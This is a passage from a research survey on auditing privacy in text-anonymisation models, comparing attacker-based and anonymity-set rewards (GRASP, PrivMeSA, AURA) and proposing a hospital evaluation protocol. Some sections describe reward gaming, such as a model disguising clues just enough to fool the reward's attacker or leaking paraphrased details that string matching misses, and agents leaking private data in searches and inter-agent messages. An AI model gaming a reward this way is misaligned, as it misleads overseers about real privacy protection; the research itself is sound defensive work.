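Early audits required many training runs, which is impractical for large models. Newer methods insert many canaries into a single run and count how many the attacker guesses correctly. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that this takes much less compute but can give a looser bound.

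Strange canaries are easier to detect and so give a better idea of the worst case, while realistic ones show the risk to typical records. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) suggests repeating a canary to test how well a model protects secrets that a small group shares. A hospital could use this to check whether a model protects facts that occur in several patients' files.

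An auditor can't establish an upper limit on ε by examining outputs, however many they check. Suppose a rewriting procedure nearly always prints "A patient was admitted after a fall" but copies its input once in a million times. An auditor who checked 10,000 outputs would have a 99% chance of seeing no copies. Yet the procedure has no finite ε for any δ below one in a million, and a health service that used it on ten million notes would publish about ten of them in full.

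## Can a reward measure the risk of re-identification directly?

Scoring outputs can help estimate how much a given reader could learn from a text about the person it describes, but it can't establish the broader guarantee of differential privacy. Researchers have tried to turn this estimate into a reward either by having an attacker model infer facts about the person from the output or by counting the people who fit what the output discloses.

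### An attacker inside the reward

Attacker-based rewards grew out of adversarial anonymisation, in which an anonymiser model rewrites a text, an attacker model tries to infer facts about its author, and the anonymiser then revises whatever revealed those facts. *AgentStealth* (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post about travelling "with my husband". The anonymiser changes this to "a partner", but the attacker still infers with fairly high confidence that the writer is married. When the anonymiser changes "a partner" to "others", the attacker can no longer infer this with confidence.

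This process works best with a large model, and a hospital may not want to send its notes to an outside company. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, therefore taught the skill to a small model, using a method they call SEAL. They used GPT-4o as anonymiser, attacker and judge on comments by invented people, then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the results. Further training taught it to prefer rewrites that revealed less and were at least as useful. One test sentence was "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", which suggests the writer is a programmer. Microsoft's commercial redaction tool left it unchanged because the sentence contains no entities. The SEAL model rewrote it as "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!"

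SEAL learns from a fixed collection of rewrites. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh start from the same kind of fine-tuned model but train it with GRPO, so it gets a score for each rewrite it produces. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model acts as both attacker and judge. The attacker looks for up to eight attributes: age, gender, education, income, location, marital status, occupation and place of birth. The privacy score is

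r_p = 0.7 × (1 − n/m) + 0.3 × (1 − c)

Here m is the number of attributes to hide, n is the number for which the attacker makes a confident guess, and c is its average confidence in those guesses. If it makes none, r_p is 1. The judge also gives a utility score, r_u, which averages readability, preservation of meaning and freedom from invented content. The full reward is

R = 0.9 × r_p + 0.1 × r_u

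This applies only if r_u is at least 0.55 (the utility floor) and the rewrite has between half and twice as many words as the source (the length band). Otherwise the reward is −1.

The table applies this formula to rewrites of Marta Lind's note. The attacker's guesses and the utility scores are assumed.

| Rewrite | Confident guesses | Average confidence | r_p | r_u | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
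| Exact copy | Age, gender, town | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| An 81-year-old from the ferry town of 4,000 was admitted in the first week of March after a fall. | Age, town | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| An older patient was admitted to a hospital in spring after a fall. | Age | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| A patient was admitted after a fall. | None | – | 1 | – | −1 |
| M. Lind was admitted to hospital on 3 March 2026 after a fall. | None | – | 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

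The reward ranks the first three rewrites sensibly. It scores the vague note above the ferry-town paraphrase, which an entity-removal reward would have ranked first. The fourth rewrite fails because it has only 7 words, while the source has 17.

But a note with her surname and exact date of admission gets the highest score, because neither is among the eight attributes. This matters less for the anonymous online comments that GRASP was built for, since they rarely contain the writer's name. A hospital would have to add names and dates to the list.

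### What training against an attacker achieved

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested GRASP on 723 comments by invented people who did not appear in the model's training data. The attacker was GLM-5, a much larger model than the one in the reward. The table shows the share of attributes GLM-5 inferred correctly and a judge's score for how much of the meaning remained.

| Version of the comments | Attributes inferred | Meaning kept |
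| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.620 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's commercial PII redaction | 0.610 | 0.94 |
| Adversarial anonymisation with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.365 | 0.76 |
| SEAL, most private setting | 0.244 | 0.47 |
| GRASP, best overall balance | 0.260 | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private setting | 0.195 | 0.42 |

Redacting entities made almost no difference to the attacker's success, which is strong evidence that removing them doesn't prevent attribute inference. GRASP cut that success by more than two thirds, but at its most private setting the comments lost more than half their meaning.

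An attacker can infer a low income from the comment "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days". GRASP rewrites it as "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live". The new sentence reads well and hides the writer's income, but it no longer says anything about the writer. Rewriting a hospital note this way would ruin it, because the note exists to record facts about one person.

The protection also varied by attribute. At the most private setting, accuracy on income fell only from 0.561 to 0.536. Accuracy on place of birth rose from 0.321 to 0.500, but that figure ranged from 0.125 to 0.500 between rounds, so it is probably based on very few comments.

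Much of the benefit seems to come from fine-tuning on good examples of adversarial anonymisation rather than from the reward itself. When GRASP and SEAL hid about the same amount, GRASP's text was slightly more useful (overall utility of 0.815 against 0.791). In AgentStealth, the attacker's top guess was wrong for 62.6% of attributes after fine-tuning and 63.7% after reinforcement learning, a tiny gain on 200 test texts. The fine-tuning may also be necessary, because the reward fell during training when Shao and colleagues skipped it.

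### Partial credit, and what to do about wrong guesses

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also trained versions of GRASP without parts of the reward. Dropping the confidence term gave the clearest result. The attacker then inferred 62.6% of the attributes on the main test and 77.3% on a set of harder texts, almost the same as for the original texts (62.0% and 78.1%).

Their explanation is that counting exposed attributes produces too many ties. Suppose all eight rewrites in a group leave the patient's age and town guessable. They get the same count, even if some make the attacker much less sure, so GRPO has no privacy difference to learn from. The utility score still differs, and it is highest for whichever rewrite changed the least. That would explain why the model trained this way hardly edited anything and scored 0.99 for utility.

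Another choice is whether to penalise every confident guess or only correct ones. AgentStealth gives full marks for anonymity whenever the attacker's guess is wrong. If a model changes "Norvik" to "Sandvik", the attacker confidently names the wrong town and the model gets full marks. GRASP penalises any confident guess, so the model gets the same penalty whether the attacker names Sandvik or Norvik.

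Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh argue that penalising only correct guesses teaches a model to disguise clues just well enough to fool the attacker used to compute the reward, and that a stronger attacker recovers them. They report that GLM-5 inferred 43.0% of the attributes on the hard texts under this reward and 37.7% under the full reward.

However, those figures compare two rounds of rewriting with three. After two rounds each, the results were 0.430 and 0.436, so the full reward did slightly worse. After three rounds each, they were 0.395 and 0.377. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.379 for the full reward after two rounds, so gaps this small may be noise. The argument about disguise is plausible, and the formula clearly permits disguise, but this experiment is weak evidence that it happened.

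Penalising every confident guess can also teach the model to delete details without improving privacy. If the attacker wrongly concludes that a patient is a nurse because the note mentions a hospital, the model learns to delete the hospital. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes an anonymiser that avoids needless edits by having an arbitrator check each alleged leak first, and that stops when no valid leaks remain. A reward could include a similar check, as long as it still penalised false details that the model had inserted.

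The utility floor limits how much meaning the model can remove. Without it, three rounds of rewriting on the hard texts cut inference to 0.313 but also cut utility to 0.677, compared with 0.377 and 0.773 for the full reward.

### Counting the people who fit

An attacker can infer someone's age and gender without knowing who they are. *PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of the anonymity set into the reward instead.

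In their system, a small model inside a hospital manages an emergency case. It reads vital signs and orders tests. It also predicts the diagnosis, whether the patient will go home, and whether the hospital will record a procedure. It can consult three remote specialists, which are copies of a stronger outside model with different instructions. The specialists can request more information, so the local model has to choose what to send them.

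The cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research collection of de-identified emergency-department records. Since the real names were gone, the researchers added invented personal details, such as a name, occupation, employer, address and next of kin. The reward for a case is

R = accuracy + 0.5 × discretion + 0.4 × anonymity

Discretion is 1 minus the share of invented details that appear in the messages to the specialists. This is an entity-removal reward that uses a list supplied by the researchers instead of a detector.

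Anonymity depends on a registry of all 205,504 patients in the collection. An attacker model reads the messages and extracts details such as age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint and how the patient arrived. A program then counts the registry patients who match. The basic score is

log k / log 205,504

The score is 1 if every patient matches, 0.19 if ten do, and 0 if only one does. Going from 1 match to 10 raises the score as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The program first calculates the score using a few kinds of detail, recalculates it as it adds more, and averages the results.

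Averaging makes the penalty for singling someone out small. Suppose four successive counts are 100,000, 20,000, 500 and 1. The average score is 0.56, compared with 0.69 if the last count had stayed at 500. After weighting, making the patient unique lowers the reward by only 0.05, while one more correct prediction out of three raises it by 0.33. The formula therefore discourages identification but doesn't prevent it.

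The weights also have to keep the model from avoiding the specialists. A model that sends them nothing discloses nothing to them, so it would normally score 1 for both discretion and anonymity. The researchers instead fixed these scores at 0.9 and 0.65, close to those of a careful consultation, so that the choice to consult would depend on accuracy.

### Why the reward covers the whole transcript

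Scoring each message separately would miss details that identify a patient only in combination. If a model told one specialist that a Norvik patient was 81 and another that the patient still worked, separate scoring would give k = 24 and k = 2,000, while scoring the messages together would give k = 1.

PrivMeSA therefore calculates anonymity from all the messages in a case. It averages this with the score for the specialist who could narrow the patient down the most, which discourages the model from sending all the information to one specialist.

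The same problem arises over several visits. The researchers tested this by finding the registry patients who matched the messages from all of a patient's visits. They counted a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer registry patients matched, following a US government rule against publishing counts below 11. The table shows the results with Gemma 4 12B as the local model.

| System | Mean accuracy | Cases that leaked a listed detail | Ten or fewer matches, single visit | Ten or fewer matches, visits linked |
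| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation (untrained, with privacy instructions) | 56% | 94% | 48% | 92% |
| PAPILLON (rewrites each message separately) | 53% | 21% | 1% | 8% |
| PrivMeSA | 59% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

PAPILLON's messages seem safe when each visit is considered alone, and the risk appears mainly when visits are linked. With a weaker local model, Granite 4.2 8B, linking narrowed 91% of PAPILLON's patients to ten or fewer matches, but still none of PrivMeSA's.

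One test patient was an 81-year-old woman who came in short of breath. The delegation system described her in enough detail that only two registry patients matched. PrivMeSA called her an older adult and withheld her work history, which left 22,799 matches. It got both predictions in the example right.

This privacy seems to have come with little loss of accuracy. A smaller experiment compared a model trained with the full reward to one trained with a reward for accuracy alone. Both got about 50% of their predictions right, but the model with the full reward leaked a listed detail in 7% of cases, compared with 40% for the accuracy-only model. The median k was 1,954 with the full reward and 20 with the accuracy-only reward.

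The training conditions mattered as much as the reward formula. A model trained with the same reward, but with specialists that never asked for personal information, leaked listed details in 81% of cases when tested with specialists that did ask. It had never had to refuse such a request during training.

The 0% figure comes from a test of only 100 patients, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The test also excluded visits in which the attacker misread a detail, because the extracted facts no longer matched the patient's own record.

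### Why rewarding linked visits made things worse

Because linking visits creates so much risk, one option is to reward the model for a large k after linking. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried this in another of their smaller experiments, using each patient's first three visits. The model trained this way sent 6.3 identifying details per visit, compared with 3.4 for a model rewarded on each visit separately. Linking narrowed 96% of its patients to ten or fewer matches, compared with 61% for the other model.

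The linked reward failed because it gave the model almost nothing to learn from. At the start of training, the model disclosed so much that linking three visits usually narrowed the candidates to a single patient. If the model disclosed less about one visit, the other two still identified the patient, so k stayed at 1 and the reward hardly changed.

Suppose the untrained model is careful in one visit out of ten, and GRPO compares eight attempts. The chance that at least one attempt is careful is 57% for a given visit, but only 0.8% for all three visits together. So in nearly every group, all the attempts get about the same anonymity score.

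In the experiment, the median k for linked visits was still 1 after 120 training steps. With the reward for single visits, the median rose from 5 to 830 over the same period. Patients who match the messages from all the visits must also match those from each single visit, so making single visits less identifying tends to protect the linked record too. PrivMeSA therefore trains on single visits and tests on linked ones.

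GRASP failed in a similar way without the confidence term. In both cases the reward described the goal reasonably well, but most of the model's early attempts got the same score. A designer might be able to add linked visits later in training, once the model has learned to be careful in each visit, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Estimating k without a registry

Most developers have no registry to count in. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model's knowledge of population statistics. Its method, BRANCH, picks out the personal details in a text, works out which depend on each other, and turns them into a series of questions. For a retired 81-year-old in Norvik, the questions might be how many people live in the town, what share of them are 81, and what share of 81-year-olds are retired. Multiplying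 the answers gives k.

Asking about retirement among 81-year-olds, instead of in the whole town, avoids the error of adding up bits as if the details were independent. About 73% of the estimates were within a factor of five of the human annotators' value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a k of 10 from a k of 10,000, but if the true k is 10, any estimate from 2 to 50 would count as correct.

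Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, built a simpler version of this estimate into a score for rewriting users' requests before they reach an outside model. They used the score to search for better prompts and didn't update the model's parameters, partly because they had only 166 example requests. The privacy part of the score is

log2(k) / log2(400 million)

The logarithm keeps small groups distinguishable. A k of 1,000 scores 0.35 and a k of 100,000 scores 0.58, whereas dividing k by 400 million would give both scores very close to zero.

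The share of listed personal details that leaked fell from 29% to 11% for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but rose from 35% to 67% for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the Qwen model's k score (multiplied by 100) fell only from 94 to 89. The prompt search didn't penalise those leaks directly, so it relied on the k score to discourage them.

Most of the k scores were above 90 both before and after the search. A score of 95 corresponds to about 150 million people, which is implausible for a text that still contains many personal details. Li, Yu and Hirschberg suggest that many rewrites either contained no personal details or contained details that the estimator couldn't find statistics for. In the latter case, the estimator uses 400 million, their figure for all English speakers. They didn't measure how often this happened.

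This fallback is a serious flaw in a reward. There are no published statistics on retired choir conductors whose sons captain ferries, so the estimator might treat that description as if it fitted everyone. A model trained on the score could then learn to keep the details that are too unusual to appear in such statistics.

### Testing the two approaches

A reward based on one attacker can miss re-identifications that another attacker would make. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which an attack had already identified the participant or a small group that probably included them. They anonymised the interviews in several ways and had three models with web access try to identify the participants. When the interviews were anonymised with one version of their method, AURA, GPT-5.1 identified 8 participants, Gemini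 3 Flash identified 10 and GPT-5.4-mini identified 14. A developer who had tested only with GPT-5.1 would have underestimated the risk.

PrivMeSA depends less on the attacker's strength, because its attacker only has to extract details that the messages state. The model used in training and the stronger one used in testing led to the same k for 371 of 453 visits. But neither attacker searched the web or tried to infer anything beyond its list of clinical and demographic details. Scores from both approaches also go out of date because, as Wen and Li point out, text that seems anonymous at release can become identifiable as outside information accumulates.

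The list of attributes is another weak point. The version of AURA that left 8 to 14 people identifiable looked for the same eight attributes as GRASP. In another version, a model with web access first examined each interview and added to the list any other details that might identify the person. The rewriting model was the same, but the attackers identified only 0 to 6 of the 53 people, and the interviews kept about as much useful information (72.0% against 72.7%). The attackers identified 26 to 40 people when Presidio masked the entities instead. AURA doesn't train a model on a reward, but the result suggests that a reward should use a list made for each source text.

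Another problem with GRASP's list is that, like an entity count, it gives every attribute equal credit. Hiding a person's gender removes about 1 bit of identifying information, while hiding that they live in Norvik, in a country of five million, removes about 10.

A registry solves the weighting problem only for the details it contains. PrivMeSA's registry has no occupations, hobbies or relatives, so these can't reduce k. The discretion term is supposed to cover the listed personal details, but it uses string matching. It counts an occupation as disclosed only if the full job title appears, and an employer only if the first word of its name does. An output such as "The patient used to conduct the church choir and lives with her son, who captains the ferry" could therefore get full marks for both discretion and anonymity.

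The researchers used the same string matching to measure leaks, so the reported 0.9% doesn't count paraphrased details. There is no evidence that PrivMeSA learned to paraphrase them, but neither its reward nor its main test would have detected such paraphrasing.

A large k also doesn't prevent attribute disclosure, because everyone who fits the description may share a diagnosis. PrivMeSA's anonymity score for k = 300 would be about 0.47, whether all 300 patients had the same injury or each had a different one.

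### What a defensible reward would combine

The two approaches cover some of each other's gaps. An attacker can find revealing details that nobody listed, and a population count can show how identifying those details are in combination. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) combines them in a test of anonymisation tools. It counts a record as re-identified if an attacker recovers a direct identifier, or if the other details the attacker recovers give more than a 20% chance of picking the right person, which corresponds to a k below 5.

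That rule gives only a yes or a no, so it would produce too many ties in training. A graded version might look like this, with k as the number of people who fit everything the attacker recovers:

| Output | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Contains a direct identifier | −1 |
| k is 10 or less | (log k / log 11) − 1 |
| k is 11 or more | Share of the facts the recipient needs, from 0 to 1 |

Below the threshold, every increase in k raises the reward, which provides a training signal. Above it, the reward depends only on usefulness, so it no longer encourages the model to delete details. Unlike in PrivMeSA, a useful answer can't make up for an identifiable patient. Nobody has trained a model on this combination, and the right threshold would depend on how much harm identification could cause.

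Most of the difficulty lies in calculating k. The evidence from GRASP, AURA and PrivMeSA suggests several requirements:

- **Who is attacking:** The attacker should be stronger than the model in training and should have whatever the recipient is likely to know. Web searches are slow and expensive, so a developer could do what AURA does and run a searching attacker once on each source text, then use a cheaper one to check whether the details it found survive in each rewrite.
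- **What the attacker reads:** It should read everything the recipient will get about the person, including earlier notes. Training may have to start with single notes and leave linked ones for later.
- **Details outside the registry:** An estimator can help, but if it has no statistics for a detail, the reward should treat that detail as identifying until a person has checked it.
- **False details:** Changing Norvik to Sandvik shouldn't earn anything. The reward needs a separate check that the output's facts agree with the source, allowing for agreed replacements such as false names.
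- **Sensitive facts:** If nearly everyone who fits the output has the same diagnosis, the output should fail even if k is large. A hospital's registry could supply these proportions. The hospital would have to choose which facts to protect this way, because applying the rule to every diagnosis would make the notes useless for research.

Entity removal is still useful in this design for checking direct identifiers. A detector is good at finding phone numbers and full names, and an output fails if it contains even one.

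Under this reward, the ferry-town paraphrase would score about −0.95 for a reader who knows the coast, because the expected number of people who fit it is about 1.1. The Safe Harbor version, "An 81-year-old was admitted in 2026 after a fall", would pass if the recipient knew only which state the patient lived in, but would score about −0.83 if the recipient knew that the note came from Norvik General. The hospital therefore has to decide who will read the notes, and what those readers already know, before it can calculate the reward.

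## What should a privacy evaluation have to show?

An evaluation should estimate how often particular readers could use a model's outputs to identify someone, learn a private fact about them, or tell that their record is in the collection. The protocol below combines methods from several studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### State who the readers are

The protocol starts with a written statement of whom the evaluation protects, from whom, and what those readers already know. A success rate means little without one, because the risk depends on the reader. At Norvik General, the protected people are the patients and anyone else the notes describe, such as Marta Lind's son. The readers might be these:

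| Reader | What the reader already has |
| --- | --- |
| University researcher | The hospital's name and a search engine |
| Neighbour who obtains the notes | Three true facts about the patient |
| Former falls-clinic secretary on the research project | The patient's referral letter |

The neighbour resembles the attacker that Xin and colleagues used. It also helps to test what happens if the originals leak, as Charpentier and Lison did by giving their attacker the unmasked judgments.

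### Use cases with known identities

Testers have to know who each text is about, or they can't count the people an attack missed. A hospital knows this for its own patients. Other developers can use invented people, as *RAT-Bench* does. It takes combinations of details such as birth date, state and occupation from US census survey data and adds invented names and phone numbers. A language model then writes a conversation, such as a medical appointment, that includes some of these details.

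Because the combinations are realistic, the benchmark can estimate how many Americans share the details that an attacker recovers. It uses the same 20% threshold for re-identification as *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*. The people it describes are invented and have left no traces online, so it can't test an attacker who searches for them. AgentDoxx can test that kind of attack because its transcripts describe real people.

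Testers should also attack the original texts to measure how much risk anonymisation removes. In *RAT-Bench*, when the texts stated people's details plainly, anonymisation reduced the share of people the attacker re-identified from 100% to an average of 44%. When the texts only hinted at those details, the share fell from 32% to an average of 28%. Someone who saw only the results after anonymisation could wrongly conclude that the tools handle hints better.

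### Attack with models that played no part in training

A model trained against one attacker may learn to hide only what that attacker notices. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured this for research assistants that read a company's private documents and search the web. They penalised an assistant during training for revealing private facts in its searches. The penalty came from a small classifier trained on the judgements of a larger model, StepFun-3.5-Flash.

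On 100 test tasks, StepFun found leaks in 38% of cases before this training and 7% after. Claude Opus 4.7, which had played no part in the training, found leaks in 52% before and 14% after. The training helped by either measure, but Claude found leaks in twice as many cases afterward as StepFun did. The two evaluations weren't fully independent, since both used a list of private facts that StepFun had written.

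The attacker in an evaluation should also know how the defence works. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defences for image classifiers against membership attacks. Adapting the attack to each defence and aiming it at the most exposed training examples revealed about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation. To test a model that rewrites hospital notes, evaluators might tell the attacker that the model tends to replace town names with descriptions.

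The test should include kinds of detail that the reward didn't cover. *RAT-Bench* tested an anonymiser that revises a text repeatedly in response to a simulated attacker. When the anonymiser had a list of all 15 attributes in the benchmark, only 2% of people in the plainly worded texts remained identifiable. When the list had only five of the 15, chosen at random, 44% remained identifiable.

An evaluation should count refusals separately, because a model that declines to attack otherwise looks the same in the results as one that tried and failed. *RAT-Bench* used GPT-4.1 as its attacker because GPT-5 often refused to guess. That avoided the refusals, but GPT-4.1 is an older model, so the benchmark's figures probably understate what current models could do.

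### Score everything released about a person together

A privacy evaluation should give the attacker everything a reader will receive about the same person, including earlier releases. In the PrivMeSA experiments, some patients who seemed anonymous in each visit alone became identifiable once the attacker linked their visits.

Identity, attribute and membership disclosure each need their own test, because passing one doesn't imply passing the others.

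| Disclosure | The attacker's task | What to compare the result with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Name the patient or pick them from a list | The same attack on the original notes |
| Attribute | State a fact that the notes should hide | A guess without the patient's own notes |
| Membership | Say whether a person's record is in the release | The same question about people whose records are not |

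The comparison for attribute disclosure follows NIST's test of whether the person's own data improved the inference. Testers can apply it to Marta Lind by repeating the attack with her notes left out of the release.

In a membership test, an attacker who says "yes" for everyone finds every member. Testers should therefore report how many members the attacker finds while wrongly flagging very few outsiders. Aerni and colleagues use a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which takes thousands of outsiders to measure.

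Testers should measure usefulness on the same outputs as privacy. Otherwise, a developer could report privacy from a cautious setting and usefulness from a permissive one. They should also test a version with the text deleted. When Xin and colleagues replaced the patient descriptions in medical exam questions with differentially private artificial ones, a model answered less accurately than when they deleted the descriptions. A good test for a hospital would be whether researchers reach the same answers from the rewritten notes as from the originals.

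### What recall measures

The simplest privacy metric is recall, the share of identifying details that a tool removes. The Text Anonymization Benchmark improves on it. To build it, Pilán and colleagues had 12 law students annotate 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, marking each detail as a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or safe to leave in.

The benchmark gives a tool credit for a detail only if the tool masks every mention of it. If a note names Marta Lind four times and a tool masks three, ordinary recall is 75%, but a reader can still see her name, so the benchmark gives no credit.

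A privacy evaluation should also report recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. According to *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023), annotators labelled 63% of the annotated text as quasi-identifiers and only 4.4% as direct identifiers. A tool that masked all the quasi-identifiers and none of the direct ones would therefore have a combined recall of about 93%.

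The table shows results on the test judgments. Precision is the share of the masked text that the annotators also wanted masked.

| Tool | Combined recall | Direct identifiers | Quasi-identifiers | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 71% | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| General named-entity recogniser | 91% | 94% | 87% | 44% |
| Longformer, trained on the benchmark | 92% | 100% | 92% | 84% |

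Presidio missed every court case number, and a case number is enough to find the applicant. The general recogniser masked these numbers only because it masked any number with at least four digits.

These scores depend on the quality of the annotations. Students who annotated the same judgment agreed on the label for 67% of details, partly because there is often more than one reasonable way to anonymise a text. The students also assumed that attackers had only public information, which excludes what a neighbour knows. Recall gives every quasi-identifier equal weight, however rare it is.

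The metric also assumes that a tool masks words, so if applied literally, it would count "the ferry town of 4,000" as a success.

### Clues that reveal something together

*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests whether a detector can find details that are harmless separately but revealing in combination. In one example, a guest asks a host for a cold fridge, a juice box by the bed and the carbohydrate content of meals, which together suggest diabetes.

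The benchmark has 5,000 artificial messages, each with facts about the sender and a policy on which facts the recipient may learn. A language model first proposed clues to a fact, and another model tried to guess the fact from them. Each clue had to score below 0.45 alone, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (certainty), and a group of two to four clues had to score at least 0.50 together. A model wrote a message around the group only if the clues met both thresholds. It also added decoys, which looked like clues but revealed nothing true about the sender.

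A detector has to find the whole group of clues and identify what those clues reveal together. The credit for completeness is the square of the share of clues found, so finding two clues out of three earns (2/3)², or about 0.44. The detector loses points for reporting facts that the policy allows the sender to share.

| Who looked for the groups | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Presidio | 0 |
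| Best of seven existing privacy detectors | 6 |
| People without help | 23 |
| Gemma 4 12B, the best small local model | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the benchmark | 80 |

The researchers tested people on 200 messages and the trained Qwen model on 1,000, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Presidio's score of zero is unsurprising because the benchmark assumes that a tool of this kind has already removed explicit identifiers. The human score is more worrying for hospitals that rely on staff to check notes before release. People scored 54 with suggestions from Claude Opus 5, but Claude scored 60 on its own.

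The trained model's score shows that a small model can learn the task, at least for messages made the same way. Real messages may be harder. The researchers searched 700 real documents and found only 20 groups that passed their checks, so they used artificial ones. The difference between a weak clue and a revealing group can also be small, since a group could qualify at 0.50 even if one of its clues scored 0.44 alone.

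*QuasiLeak-Bench* scores detectors and doesn't test rewritten text. Removing one clue may be enough to prevent an inference, so a developer could adapt the benchmark by rewriting each message and checking whether an attacker can still infer the fact. This would still measure only attribute disclosure, not whether someone can be identified, since a message that reveals diabetes may still fit thousands of people.

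### Attack success and k

Attack success, the share of people an attacker correctly identifies, is the most direct measure of identity disclosure. But it is only a lower bound on the risk, since a better attacker might identify more people. It also doesn't count wrong identifications, so testers should also report precision, the share of the attacker's identifications that are correct.

The size of the anonymity set, k, depends less on the attacker's skill, but it doesn't account for details outside the registry. Testers should report the whole distribution of k, because the median can be high even when some patients have few matches. When Wang and colleagues linked patients' visits that had been rewritten separately, the median k was 1,183, but 8% of patients had ten or fewer matches. Even when k is large, attribute disclosure needs a separate test.

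### What a test of 143 people can show

Suppose an attacker fails to identify any of 143 randomly chosen patients. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^143. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/143) ≈ 0.021

So the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 2.1%. If the hospital releases notes on 100,000 patients, up to 2,100 of them could be identifiable. A single success in the test would raise the bound to about 3.3%.

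If no attack in a test succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of people tested. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a hospital would need to test about 3,000 patients with no successes. Testing 3,000 notes about 200 patients wouldn't be enough, because notes about the same person aren't independent. The bound applies only to the attackers in the test.

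With several attackers, the average success rate may not show how many people are exposed. If ten attackers each identify 10% of patients, the average is 10%, but the share of patients exposed can range from 10%, if they all identify the same patients, to 100%, if no two identify the same patient.

In AgentDoxx, after Wen and Li replaced true details with false ones, the average attacker identified 34% of the people, but 99 of the 143 people, or 69%, were identified by at least one of the 12 attackers. The average included an old model with no web search, which identified only 6%. Adding weak attackers like that lowers the average without making anyone safer.

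The combined figure can overstate what one person could do, because someone who ran all 12 attackers might get several names and not know which was right. Testers should therefore report the average, the best single attacker and the combined figure.

### Report the most exposed people separately

Any overall rate can hide a few people who have no protection. Aerni and colleagues give the example of a deliberately bad defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and protects everyone else. In a dataset of 50,000 people, exposing that person would raise the standard measure by at most 1 in 50,000. The defence looks better as the dataset grows, even though that person is no safer.

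Random samples can also miss small groups. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients are so unusual that an attacker always identifies them. A random sample of 143 has a 24% chance of containing none of them, and the test would then find no problem. Testers should deliberately sample people who are likely to be exposed, such as the very old, patients with rare diseases, people who have been in the news and patients with long files. They should report a separate result and upper bound for each group.

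Testers can also add invented patients with unusual combinations of details to both the notes and the registry, much as auditors of differential privacy insert canaries.

### Check what agents search for and send

An agent that can search the web or consult other models can disclose information in its queries as well as in its final answer. Suppose an agent preparing a note about Marta Lind searches for "Norvik choir conductor son ferry captain fall". Even if the finished note is vague, the search company has already received the description.

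*MosaicLeaks* gives an example in which no single search reveals the private information. An assistant looks up the 2020 traffic growth of a company, Lee's Market. It finds 15% in a private document, then searches the web for the year when some other figure was 15%. Someone who sees all the searches can infer the company's growth.

*AgentLeak* (2026) examined 4,979 runs of multi-agent systems in healthcare, finance, law and business. In 41.7% of the violations, private data leaked inside the system, mainly in messages between agents, but did not appear in the final output.

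Instructions to protect privacy can make the final answer especially misleading. When Wen and Li told their attackers to respect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but the subject's name had appeared in the search results in 62% of its transcripts. Across all attackers, 58% of answers that withheld a name still described the person in some detail.

An evaluation should record every search, message, stored memory and answer, and assess each according to who can see it. For example, a message may be acceptable between two models inside a hospital but not when sent to an outside company.

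### Three objections

Attackers improve after release. On the unaltered versions of the 143 AgentDoxx transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified up to 95%. A test result therefore needs a date, and the hospital should repeat the test as models improve. Repeating the test works best when the hospital can still withdraw access to the notes. It can't recall a public dataset, so public releases should have to pass with a much larger margin.

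Another objection is that test data with real identities are themselves sensitive. Wen and Li haven't released their transcripts or the identities behind them, and are designing a hosted service with controlled access instead. For a hospital, an attacker that searches the web would also send patients' details to a search company. The hospital could instead run an attacker with freely downloadable weights on its own computers and give it a stored collection of web pages. *MosaicLeaks* uses such a fixed collection, though for consistency and cost rather than secrecy. An attacker limited to stored pages would miss anything outside them, so the hospital could add a live-search test with volunteers who consent.

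The third objection is that a full evaluation is too slow to run at every training step. PrivMeSA's main training run scored 12,800 attempts in 48 hours. The five most accurate attackers in AgentDoxx took an average of 41 to 258 seconds per transcript. Running one of them on all 12,800 attempts, one at a time, would take 6 to 38 days. Running the attacks in parallel would take less time but would not reduce the total compute.

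### Dividing the work

The third objection is right about training but not about release. *MosaicLeaks* already uses a classifier that takes little compute for training and models that take more for evaluation. The proposed division below extends that idea, and no published system uses all of it.

| When | Test | What the result decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every training step | A detector for direct identifiers, plus a small classifier or registry count | The reward |
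| Every saved version | Strong attackers on a few hundred outputs | Whether to continue training or repair the reward |
| Before release | New attackers and new cases, with every reader and kind of disclosure | Whether to release the outputs |

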